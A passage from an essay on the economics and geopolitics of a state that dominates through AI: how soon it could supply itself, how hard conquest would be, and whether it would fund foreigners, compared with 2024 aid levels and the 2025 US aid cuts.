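Much also depends on how soon an AI-dominant power could supply itself. Other countries would have time to find new sources of leverage if it needed Dutch machines or foreign copper for fifty years, but they would face the commitment problem almost at once if it needed them for only five. Forethought expects a leading AI project to be more powerful the less it needs outsiders, but says that nobody knows how concentrated rapid progress would be.

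It is also unknown how hard it will be to conquer and police a country by force. That difficulty has protected many populations that had nothing to sell. If robots remain poor at police work, or if cheap drones help defenders more than attackers, small countries could keep that protection even without leverage from trade.

The two sides also differ over whether a power with nothing to gain from foreigners would still help them. Drago and Laine think competition would discourage generosity, because a state that taxed its AI companies to support people might fall behind its rivals. That argument applies to a close race. An AI-dominant power would have no rival to fear, and helping others could cost it very little. Forethought imagines the United States producing 99 per cent of world output. If the US economy were 100 times the size of today's world economy, which is roughly $100 trillion a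 year, its income would be about $10,000 trillion a year. Paying 4 billion foreigners $5,000 each would cost $20 trillion, or 0.2 per cent of that income.

Rich countries gave 0.33 per cent of their national income in aid in 2024, so a payment of that size would not require unusual generosity. But the payment would depend entirely on the donor. In 2025 the United States cut most of its foreign aid programmes and closed the agency that ran them. Clinics in Malawi lost staff and medicines, and the Malawian government had nothing it could withhold in response.
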